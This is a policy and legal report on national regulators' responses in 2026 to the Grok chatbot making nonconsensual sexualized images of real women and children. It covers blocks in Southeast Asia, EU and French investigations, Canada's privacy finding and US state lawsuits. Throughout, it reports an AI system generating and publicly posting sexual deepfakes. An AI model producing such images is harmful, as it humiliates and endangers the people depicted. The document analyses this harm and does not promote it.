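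Regulators then looked beyond Grok to AI tools in general. Government decrees in 2026 placed new obligations on AI applications and app stores, and the ANPD began monitoring how well companies had prepared for them. In August the Ministry of Justice asked the agency and the federal police to block 80 websites that used AI to make fake nudes (Lopes, 2026, *Ministério da Justiça pede à PF e à ANPD bloqueio*). By then the ANPD had suspended live streaming on the chat platform Discord and planned to check other platforms and AI tools (Panho, 2026, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*). The agency was more willing to restrict a single feature than it had been in January, when Idec asked it to restrict one in Grok.

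In a compliance plan for Brazil's October elections, X (2026) still described Grok's developer as a separate company responsible for how the system worked.

In late November the ANPD, the Ministry of Justice and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards against images of child sexual abuse, as reports of such exploitation rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026). The new children's statute supports that work but does not cover adults. For women such as Yukari, the main regulatory protection is still the data protection argument of January, and the ANPD has not yet published a decision against X based on it.

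## Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines: blocking Grok

Indonesia blocked the Grok chatbot on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised better safeguards. Brazil had shut down X in 2024 but never blocked Grok, and its authorities issued their recommendation ten days after Indonesia's block.

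### How an access block works

Internet providers often carry out a government's block through the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers. The provider's DNS server stops giving the correct numerical address for the blocked site, so the browser or app cannot connect. People can get around this by using another company's DNS server or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere.

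A company that geoblocks, as X promised to do on 14 January, can switch off one feature and leave the rest running. Internet providers usually cannot block a single feature. They can enforce a ban on the whole of X, like Brazil's in 2024, but that cuts off everyone's posts and messages along with Grok.

Grok was hard to block because it ran in several places. Its website and standalone app had their own addresses, which internet providers could block, but the Grok account and the chat function inside X used X's addresses. Because X encrypts its traffic, a provider can generally see that someone is connected to X but not that they are asking Grok for a picture. Without X's help, a government could block Grok's website and app, or all of X, but not only Grok's public replies on X.

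### What users could still reach

Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction applied only to Grok, not to X (Bernama, 2026). The day after the block began, the Malaysian news site TRP found that internet providers had blocked Grok's website and app but that Grok still worked inside X (*MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)*, 2026). The simplest explanation is that nobody had blocked X. TRP thought a VPN or a different DNS server might be the reason, but the VPN theory came from Grok itself.

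Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, did not specify which Grok services the government had blocked. When the newspaper Kompas tried Grok at 7 a.m. on 12 January, two days into the block, it answered questions on both its own website and X. Only paying subscribers could use the image tools freely, a restriction X itself had imposed. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, suggested that the block was still taking effect or that people were using VPNs. After the announcement, some X users also complained of failed direct messages and trouble posting comments. The block may have accidentally disrupted X, but nobody seems to have established the cause.

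The Philippine telecoms regulator ordered providers to block Grok within 24 hours. Soon after the order, a writer at Tech Pilipinas could still use Grok and thought it was unclear whether X would be affected.

The blocks therefore had little effect on the Grok account on X, which was the source of most of the trouble. They also could not stop people in other countries from using Grok. A user in London could still have it edit a Malaysian woman's photograph, and the result would appear under her post, where people in Malaysia could see it.

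### The laws behind the blocks

Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems. Article 9 requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the article covers facilitating such material, the ministry did not have to decide whether the user or the company had made a picture. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, based the case on initial findings about Grok's safeguards and on people's privacy and rights over their own image, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Hafid called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The ministry also summoned X to explain itself.

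The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had already sent notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. X Corp replied on 7 and 9 January, mostly by describing how users could report bad content. SoyaCincau (2026) reported that the MCMC found this did not address the risks in Grok's design and operation. The criticism was fair, because a woman can report a picture only after Grok has posted it.

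The MCMC cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to transmit obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content. Section 233 does not mention blocking. For blocking, the regulator normally relies on section 263, which requires licensed providers to help prevent offences.

The Philippine block had the weakest legal basis. On 16 January, Henry Aguda, the secretary of information and communications technology, had his department's cybercrime centre request the block under the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). GMA News' *DICT* reported that the centre cited the Act's prison terms of six to twelve years for "cybersex". But that offence concerns the display of sexual organs or sexual activity for some kind of payment, which does not describe a photo edited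 to show someone in a bikini. The Act had let the justice department block online data without a court order, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in 2014, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*.

Aguda also told a radio station that Grok had broken the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to YugaTech's *Philippines restricts Grok over child pornography concerns*. Congress had replaced that law in 2022, but child protection was still the better argument. The 2009 Act had required the National Telecommunications Commission to write rules mandating software that blocks child sexual abuse material, so Philippine law had long accepted filtering for this purpose. Blocking an entire chatbot that can also make legal pictures goes much further than filtering illegal ones.

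### What the companies promised

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Main law cited | Grounds for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Written commitment from X Corp |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | xAI's commitments and an official assessment |

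xAI had contacted Aguda before the block took effect, and he said he was open to lifting it immediately. By 19 January his department considered the immediate problem solved, though it gave no details of the fixes, Technobaboy (2026) noted. This sat badly with the government's earlier demand for enforceable action and not just assurances, which BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reported.

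Philippine officials also described the promise in different ways. The cybercrime centre announced on 21 January that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that would have ended all photo editing. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) described a narrower commitment to block deepfakes and explicit content. Two days later the department listed stricter moderation, tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's usage policies, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. xAI could meet those terms and still let users edit photographs of strangers.

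The cybercrime centre and the telecoms regulator led a technical assessment of Grok, but it is unclear what they tested or when. The Daily Tribune places the assessment before the block, while Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) places it before the ban was lifted. The government does not appear to have published the results.

Malaysia relied even more openly on the company's assurances. Hendrix and Jahangir recorded that on 11 January the MCMC said it would deal with X and xAI "subject to demonstrable compliance with Malaysian law". It lifted the restriction on 23 January, after X reported extra safety measures (Wong 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). In its statement, quoted by The Vibes, the regulator referred to a meeting with X and to "clarifications and initial confirmations", and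 promised continued monitoring, but did not mention any tests of its own.

Indonesia waited longest to restore access and attached the clearest conditions. X Corp wrote to Hafid promising technical protections, limits on certain features, changes to its internal policies, and procedures for responding to incidents. IBTimes UK's *Indonesia is Able to Use Grok Again* noted that the specifics were not public. Sabar said in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post (2026) that the letter was "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". He called the restoration part of a "measurable" enforcement mechanism, according to Marketech APAC (2026). Without published measures, however, only the ministry and X could tell whether the company was keeping its promises. *Indonesia says it will restore access to Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot* reported that Indonesia could suspend Grok again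 if it found violations.

### The argument for a temporary block

Grok posted pictures within moments, and deleting one later does not undo the humiliation or remove the copies people have made. Investigations take months, while a government can impose a block in a day and lift it as quickly. Blocking only Grok also lets people keep using the rest of X.

In *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Trajano (2026) described the three blocks as conditional and corrective. Access would return once the companies obeyed local law and added preventive safeguards. The governments could act quickly because they already had experience blocking pornography and gambling sites.

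Two Indonesian experts quoted by Ashri also supported the block. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads the undergraduate AI programme at the University of Indonesia, thought it justified but insufficient. Krisnadhi said xAI could easily prevent such deepfakes by technical means, but doubted the company wanted to. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, of the anti-disinformation group Mafindo, wanted the government to block other "nudification" apps as well.

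The MCMC called its restriction "preventive and proportionate". Roughly, a measure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, restricts no more than necessary and does more good than harm. Malaysia has the strongest case that its restriction was necessary, because it sent two notices and considered two replies before it acted.

The Philippines has a weaker claim, because X had announced broader restrictions the day before Aguda announced the block, and xAI was already offering to talk. The acting head of the cybercrime centre said X's pledge would not change the decision, according to Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes*. This was reasonable, because X's announcement concerned Grok on X. A week later, the New York Times found that the separate app and website, which were the parts a block could reach, still made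 sexual content.

The blocks make more sense as a way to pressure the companies than as direct protection for women, since Grok remained available inside X. X or xAI gave each of the three governments some commitment, while Japan, which had only asked, was still waiting for a reply after a week. But X also answered India and Brazil, which had not blocked anything. X later told Brazil that its full technical fixes took effect worldwide on 20 January, a day before the Philippines lifted its block and three days before Malaysia did, so the companies may have been offering both governments changes they were making anyway.

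### Objections and the governments' replies

A determined abuser can easily evade a block with a VPN, and Trajano warned that bans could drive users to circumvent them or push the content into less regulated spaces. Supporters of blocking can answer that it still deters casual users, who made most of the requests on X. But those users could tag Grok on X without a VPN.

The blocks also stopped people from using Grok lawfully, for example to answer questions and write text, because they covered the whole service and not just the image tools. Aguda replied that Grok's presence in the Philippines was "really just small" compared with ChatGPT and Claude, according to Tech Pilipinas. Its small presence meant that the block affected fewer lawful users, but also that it prevented less abuse and gave xAI less reason to change its product.

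Musk called the blocks censorship and complained that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT could also put people in bikinis. When Kompas tested this, ChatGPT raised concerns about sexual clothing and the person's age, while Gemini responded to the request. Musk's comparison leaves out Grok's most harmful feature, the Grok account's automatic public posting. But the website and app that providers could block did not post pictures publicly by default, so they were much more like Gemini than the account was.

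The most serious objection is that the laws are too broad. Section 233's ban on "grossly offensive" content can cover a harsh political post as well as a sexualized deepfake. In 2021 Malaysian prosecutors used the section to charge Heidy Quah, a refugee rights activist, over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. Indonesia's 2020 regulation covers material that disturbs public order, and the ministry used it in 2022 to block PayPal for about a day and the gaming service Steam for a few days because they had not registered. A government that uses such laws to block an abusive image tool gains practice in using them, and the public may be less likely to object the next time.

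DNS blocking adds to this risk because it is easy for governments to use and hard for outsiders to inspect. The Stimson Center's *Understanding DNS Blocking* describes proposals for public blocklists, independent review and accessible ways to seek redress. The three governments announced their blocks on Grok, which is better than blocking it secretly, but Indonesia did not specify what it had blocked, and none of the three seems to have published its evidence.

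The governments replied that they were protecting people's rights and safety. Trajano accepts this and argues that the blocks were based on digital safety and platform accountability, not "moral regulation". The officials' language about consent and dignity supports that reading, but their reasons in this case do not narrow the laws they used.

In September, Fahmi denied the wider charge that the MCMC was a political tool. He argued that platforms make the final decision on removals, so even a complaint from him might not succeed (Akmal, 2026, *MCMC alat politik?*). That fairly describes removal requests, but a platform has no choice when the regulator orders internet providers to block it. Two months later, the MCMC sued Google for not removing enough content.

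### Malaysia's legal action and later steps

On 13 January the MCMC announced that it would take X Corp and xAI to court for failing to protect Malaysian users. It had appointed solicitors and said proceedings would begin shortly (Wong, 2026, *MCMC to take legal action against X over Grok misuse*). The regulator said the companies could be liable "even though the content was user-generated" (The Vibes, 2026, *MCMC to initiate legal action against X, xAI soon*).

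No lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and the MCMC does not seem to have announced that it dropped the case. It may have lost interest once X reported new safeguards, or it may have threatened to sue mainly to obtain them.

The regulator has sued other platforms. In 2025 it sued Telegram and two of its channels, and won a default judgment against the channels, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC presses ahead with legal action against X over user safety* (2026). In November 2026 it filed two suits against Google, seeking 600 million ringgit in total, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC sues Google for RM600m over ‘systemic failure’ to curb harmful content* (2026). One suit concerned gambling and scams on YouTube. The other concerned republished videos of a blogger known as Papagomo, and the content the MCMC called harmful included statements against government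 leaders. Critics of broad content laws worry about this kind of use, although 99.8% of the 74,703 reports behind the first suit were about gambling.

Malaysia also issued general codes under its Online Safety Act 2025. They require licensed platforms to reduce the risk that users will see harmful content, but give the platforms some choice of method, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code*. The codes are a more lasting approach than a block, though they were not written specifically for Grok.

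Within days of Indonesia deciding to restore access, Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualized images of people without their consent. Even so, none of the three countries appears to have blocked it again in 2026.

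## The European Union, Canada, Australia and the United States: investigations and lawsuits

The European Commission began investigating X six days before Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February 2026, and was still investigating in early December. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X Corp and xAI had broken privacy law, but he could not fine them or order them to change Grok. In the United States, federal agencies kept using Grok while state attorneys general pursued the companies, and Oregon and Virginia sued them on 23 November.

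### What an investigation adds to a letter

A company can choose what to include in its reply to a government's letter. X's first reply to India left out how much content it had removed, and officials could do little except ask again. Investigators with statutory powers can usually demand documents and question staff, and a company that refuses or lies can face penalties. Investigations can also make internal records public, as Canada's inquiry did with xAI's "low" rating for the risk of sexualized deepfakes.

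If investigators find a breach, victims can cite the finding in their own lawsuits. But an investigation takes time, because investigators have to let the company answer the case against it and reach a decision that will survive an appeal.

| Authority | Start of the Grok case (2026) | Strongest outcome available | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 26 January | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No decision |
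| Paris prosecutors | January, within an older investigation | Criminal prosecution | No known court ruling |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million if higher | No known decision |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | Findings, recommendations and an application to court | Breach found on 11 June |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Lawsuit | No known outcome |
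| Attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia | 23 November | Court orders and civil penalties | Lawsuits pending |

### The European Commission's case

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, and the Commission enforces those duties itself. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them.

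The Commission's order of 8 January required X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. The order did not accuse X of anything or require it to hand anything over. But xAI was changing Grok's safeguards that same week, and investigators would later need to know how the earlier ones had worked.

In September 2025 the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including antisemitic posts from earlier that year, according to its January 2026 announcement, carried by IT-Online. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little access to data.

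The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It also covers whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before introducing Grok functions that had a "critical impact" on those risks. At the same time, the Commission widened its 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts.

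The separate assessment may be the easiest issue to settle, since the Commission knows whether it received one. X could still argue that it was not required to submit one. xAI argued similarly in Canada that the public Grok account needed no privacy assessment of its own because it gave users only "an alternative means of access" to existing functions.

X's risk reports are unlikely to help the company. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed every version of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system. This is hard to dispute for the public account and the chat function inside X, but more debatable for the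 separate app, which a different company operated and people could use without visiting X.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before an investigation ends. It saw no need for them in January, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. Once the Commission opened the case, national regulators could no longer pursue it under the DSA, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* noted, so none of them could use that law to act faster.

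The next formal step would normally be preliminary findings. X could then read the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission would consult a board of national regulators before deciding on a breach and a fine. The Commission's earlier case against X took two years to reach a fine. If the Grok case takes as long, a decision would come in early 2028. The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements has been slower. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

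DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributed the slow pace partly to the complexity of the law and also considered the role of geopolitics, which now includes heavy American pressure on the Commission. Outsiders can't easily judge how the Grok case is going, because the Commission generally keeps its evidence secret. Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026) reported that even the Commission's decision to fine X in 2025 became public through a committee of the US House of Representatives. On 3 December, Vergnolle still wrote of the outcome of the Grok investigation as yet to come.

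### The EU's ban on nudification tools

While that investigation continued, the EU added a ban on "nudification" to its AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the EU ban, which forbids companies to supply or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. A second clause covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

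A general chatbot can fall under the EU ban even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as ways to detect abuse. Grok's legality under the ban would therefore depend on whether its safeguards are adequate. Regulators and companies will probably argue about what counts as adequate, especially where a few users get around a filter that stops most requests.

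The phrase "intimate parts" leaves a larger gap. A bikini covers those parts, so the ban probably does not apply to bikini edits, the kind Grok's users requested most often. It would apply to nude images and might apply to images of people in transparent clothing. Britain's new offence has much the same limit.

Enforcement also depends on national authorities, which some countries have not yet organized. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

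Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The objection is fair for the public Grok account, which the DSA already covered. But the ban is useful for the Grok app and website, where it is less certain that the DSA applies, and for small undressing apps that will never have 45 million users. The ban cannot be used to punish what Grok did in January, because it was not yet in force.

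On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple and Google for information about their measures against sexual deepfakes, according to *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. In January, campaigners and three American senators had urged the two companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

### France and Ireland

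French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal", and asked the media regulator to check whether X was complying with the DSA. The prosecutors could act quickly because they were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. They widened that case to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

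On 3 February the prosecutors' cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The search was part of a French criminal investigation, separate from the Commission's DSA case, although *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) described it as part of an inquiry into X's compliance with European digital safety law. A search lets investigators collect evidence before a company decides what to disclose, and no other government is known to have carried one out over Grok.

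The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April, and also summoned X employees as witnesses. Musk did not attend. The prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. Still, it showed how little a summons can achieve against someone who lives abroad. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. That accusation would be much more serious than one of weak safeguards, and harder to prove. No French court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

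X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is usually its lead regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In February the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for processing people's data through Grok, had followed the law's basic principles, had built in data protection from the start, and had assessed the risks beforehand. Canada's findings are relevant to the last question because they describe what the companies' assessments left out. The Irish commission does not appear to have published a decision.

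Irish police investigated individual images. They had about 200 cases involving Grok by 14 January and 244 by 3 March, around half concerning suspected CSAM. These cases mainly put users at risk of prosecution, which fitted one Irish minister's view that users were responsible.

X declined an invitation to appear before the Irish parliament's media committee on 4 February, although Meta, Google and TikTok had agreed to attend.

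### Canada's finding

On 10 January, Canada's government ruled out a ban on X. Five days later the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, extended his investigation of X to cover sexualized deepfakes and xAI. He had opened it in February 2025 over X's use of personal information to train AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026).

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found on 11 June that X Corp and xAI had broken two rules in Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The law requires a company to have a person's consent before it uses their information. Even with consent, the company may use the information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

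Dufresne reasoned much as Brazil's data protection agency had, and concluded that the companies needed each person's express consent because sexual images are so sensitive and harmful. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining this consent. They argued that users, not the companies, were using the information, and that they did so for "personal" or "artistic" purposes. Dufresne answered that the companies had built the tool, ran it as a business and collected users' prompts and pictures under their own privacy policies.

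He accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that could make sexualized deepfakes without consent. He thought they could have built in strong safeguards before the launch at comparable cost and with the same benefits for users. He conceded that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a service like X, but held that the companies could not rely on a difficulty they had created themselves. In practice, if the companies cannot check consent, their only safe option is to make Grok refuse requests for sexualized deepfakes.

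The companies' own assessments weakened their defence. xAI's privacy assessment did not examine the public Grok account. X Corp had assessed only an older image model, Aurora, and did not add the newer one, Grok Imagine, until March 2026. The updated document cited the events of December as evidence that X's incident response was effective, but Dufresne disagreed.

He made five recommendations, and the companies accepted all but the first:

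- suspend Grok Imagine on every product until they could show that its safeguards worked;
- develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products, within six months;
- pay for an independent audit of Grok's safeguards every year until they had fully resolved the problem;
- document, within six months, that they were looking for sexualized deepfakes proactively;
- report within three months on planned improvements, such as clearer warnings and better risk assessments.

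The companies argued that new safeguards had made a suspension unnecessary. For example, they had stopped nonpaying users from making images in the Imagine section of the Grok app. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards worked. Dufresne classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved, because the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards were effective. He told reporters that the measures belonged "at the outset, not after the fact", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

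The commissioner could do little about the refusal himself because he cannot issue orders or fines. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) acknowledges this and calls for both powers. The commissioner can ask the Federal Court for an order, but that means starting another case. The companies accepted only the recommendations that required paperwork, rejecting the one that would have removed the product. The independent audits they promised could still be valuable, since no other government appears to have won a similar commitment. The six-month deadlines fall in December, and no audit seems to be public yet.

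The day before the findings came out, Canada's government introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots. Members of parliament had already amended a criminal bill to cover AI-made and "nearly nude" intimate images. They voted down a broader proposal that would have included images of people in transparent swimwear or covered in blood or bruises, both of which Grok's users had requested.

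### Australia's request for information

*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked X for details of its safeguards against the misuse of Grok but did not open formal proceedings. The regulator said X had already received transparency notices about child sexual exploitation and generative AI. Under Australian law, a company must answer such notices or risk a penalty, so eSafety had a stronger option if X responded poorly to its request.

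Australian law also provides a remedy that British women such as Samantha Smith lacked. Victims in Australia can complain directly to eSafety about an intimate image, including an altered one, and the regulator can order the platform to remove it. This option may have made a broad investigation seem less urgent.

Neither X's answer nor any later formal step against X over Grok appears to have become public in Australia. Without published findings, it is impossible to tell whether eSafety was satisfied or just stopped pursuing the matter.

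The regulator told Jahangir that it was working closely with counterparts abroad who had seen similar patterns. Several of them, including Ofcom, belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. But the network has no enforcement powers, and its members work under different laws that limit the information they may share. Privacy regulators in Britain, Canada and Ireland therefore ran separate inquiries into largely the same conduct.

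### The United States: federal inaction and state lawsuits

The federal government had the most direct power over US-based companies but did the least with it. Branch, who works for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote in February that it had used none of the options other governments had tried. The Energy Department was testing Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Soon after the surge in images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. Under White House guidance, agencies are to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot reduce its risks, but Branch found no visible sign that they had reassessed Grok.

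Branch criticizes both agencies' continued use of Grok and the absence of any federal enforcement against X. The second complaint is more serious. An agency that uses Grok to summarize documents does not expose anyone to its image tools, so continued use is weak evidence that officials ignored the deepfakes.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, already covered some of the images. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. However, platforms did not have to comply with the removal rule until May 2026, and the Act covers nude and sexually explicit images but not ordinary bikini edits.

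State attorneys general, who enforce their states' own laws, were more active. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general called on xAI to stop letting Grok produce sexual deepfakes. Their joint letter was not binding, but every signatory could investigate or sue. Private and local lawsuits came sooner than state ones. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualized images of her. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued over child abuse images made from their photographs, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law.

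Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November against SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the renamed xAI. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, noted that both attorneys general are Democrats. Their argument, as set out in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), has two main parts:

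1. The companies deceived consumers. They claimed to have strong safeguards and "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation while Grok was producing the images.
2. The weak safeguards were a business decision. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that lagged behind its competitors.

Consumer protection law suits this case because it applies to the company's own statements. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but that protection is less likely to cover false advertising. A false advertising claim also avoids some of the difficulty over bikini pictures, since a promise about safety can be misleading even if an individual image is legal.

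The deception claim looks easier to prove than the claim that executives wanted nonconsensual images, because a court can compare what the companies promised with what Grok did. The executives might have meant "spicy mode" for images of imaginary people or consenting adults. Internal messages could show what they intended, and the states can demand those messages through the lawsuits.

The suits rely heavily on the CCDH estimate of 3 million sexualized images. They also cite the CCDH finding that almost 30% of the images of children it identified were still available on X a week or more after someone flagged them. That finding supports the deception claim more directly than the total does, because it concerns how X handled material it could have removed. The states want court orders against the alleged practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the return of illegal profits.

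The company replied on X that "protecting children is non-negotiable". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards, though Canada's commissioner had found its response too slow. The statement described safeguards against "explicit images of minors or real people", which leaves out most of the bikini edits.

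The company added that people who try to make such material should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law". In July it had sued a user it accused of making CSAM with Grok. It also reports suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such tips to the police. According to Harrison Dupré, the center has found that more than 90% of xAI's reports lack the information needed to act on them.

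## Who counts as the maker of a Grok image

If a Grok picture is the user's content, X may be only its host, and safe-harbour laws may protect the company. If the picture is the company's own content, the company has published a sexualized image of a real woman. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have settled this question for Grok.

### X's position

X's defence combines three claims:

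1. **The user makes the image by asking for it.** On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok makes images "only according to user requests", in a post that HODL FM (2026) reproduced. His earlier warning that making illegal content with Grok would have the same consequences as uploading it rests on the same idea.
2. **The Grok account is an account like any other.** X Brasil told the Ministry of Justice that X applied "the same review, rules and policies" to it as to everyone else.
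3. **The companies are separate.** X Brasil said that xAI operated the Grok account, and that X Brasil itself had no technical or legal means of intervening in how the platform worked.

Patrick O'Donovan, Ireland's media minister, also placed responsibility on the people who used Grok to make the images. Few people dispute that those users are responsible, but the law can also hold the company liable for the same picture.

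X's claims are also hard to reconcile. If the Grok account is an ordinary account, whoever runs it should answer for its posts, and X Brasil said xAI runs it. Treating the account as ordinary therefore helps X Corp, which can present itself as a host, but leaves xAI responsible for the posts. To protect both companies, X has to treat the person who typed the request as the author, even though that person's account did not post the picture.

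Brazilian courts are unlikely to accept the argument that the companies are separate. Yasmin Curzi, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, told Dias that the argument was "legally very weak", because X had built Grok into the network and promoted it, and both companies profited. Mariana Valente, who teaches law at the University of St. Gallen, said Brazilian courts had long rejected such arguments. The Supreme Court rejected one in 2024, when it used Starlink's money to pay X's fines.

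Elsewhere the defence may be stronger, because courts usually treat two companies as separate even when they have the same owner. But X Corp chose to offer Grok to its users, which may be enough to make it liable. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. That company may then have a claim against the developer. On this view, X Corp could not tell a victim to claim against xAI instead, but it could try to recover its losses from xAI.

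### The co-author argument

In their joint recommendation of 20 January, MPF, Senacon and ANPD argued that X had helped to make the pictures. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, limits a platform's liability for content that third parties publish.
2. Third parties do not make Grok's deepfakes alone. A user supplies the request, and an AI tool that X offers to the public produces the image.
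3. X is therefore a co-author of the image and not just an intermediary, so it is "highly questionable" that the limit applies.

The agencies added that X is not a neutral host, because it sets the rules for its network and influences which posts people see. The ANPD's separate data protection analysis also stressed that X had chosen to build Grok into the platform.

Hardly anyone calls Adobe the co-author of a picture made in Photoshop, but a Grok user does much less of the work, even when the picture is the same. Someone using traditional editing software has to find or paint a body, fit it to the face and match the light. A Grok user types a few words, and the model determines what the body looks like. A new Minnesota law against "nudification" draws a similar line by exempting work that depends on a human creator's substantial skill and judgment.

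X's decision to build Grok into the network is weaker evidence of authorship. Buying a printing press does not make a newspaper the author of the articles it prints. The decision is a better reason to hold X responsible for Grok's safeguards, which can be done without deciding who the author is.

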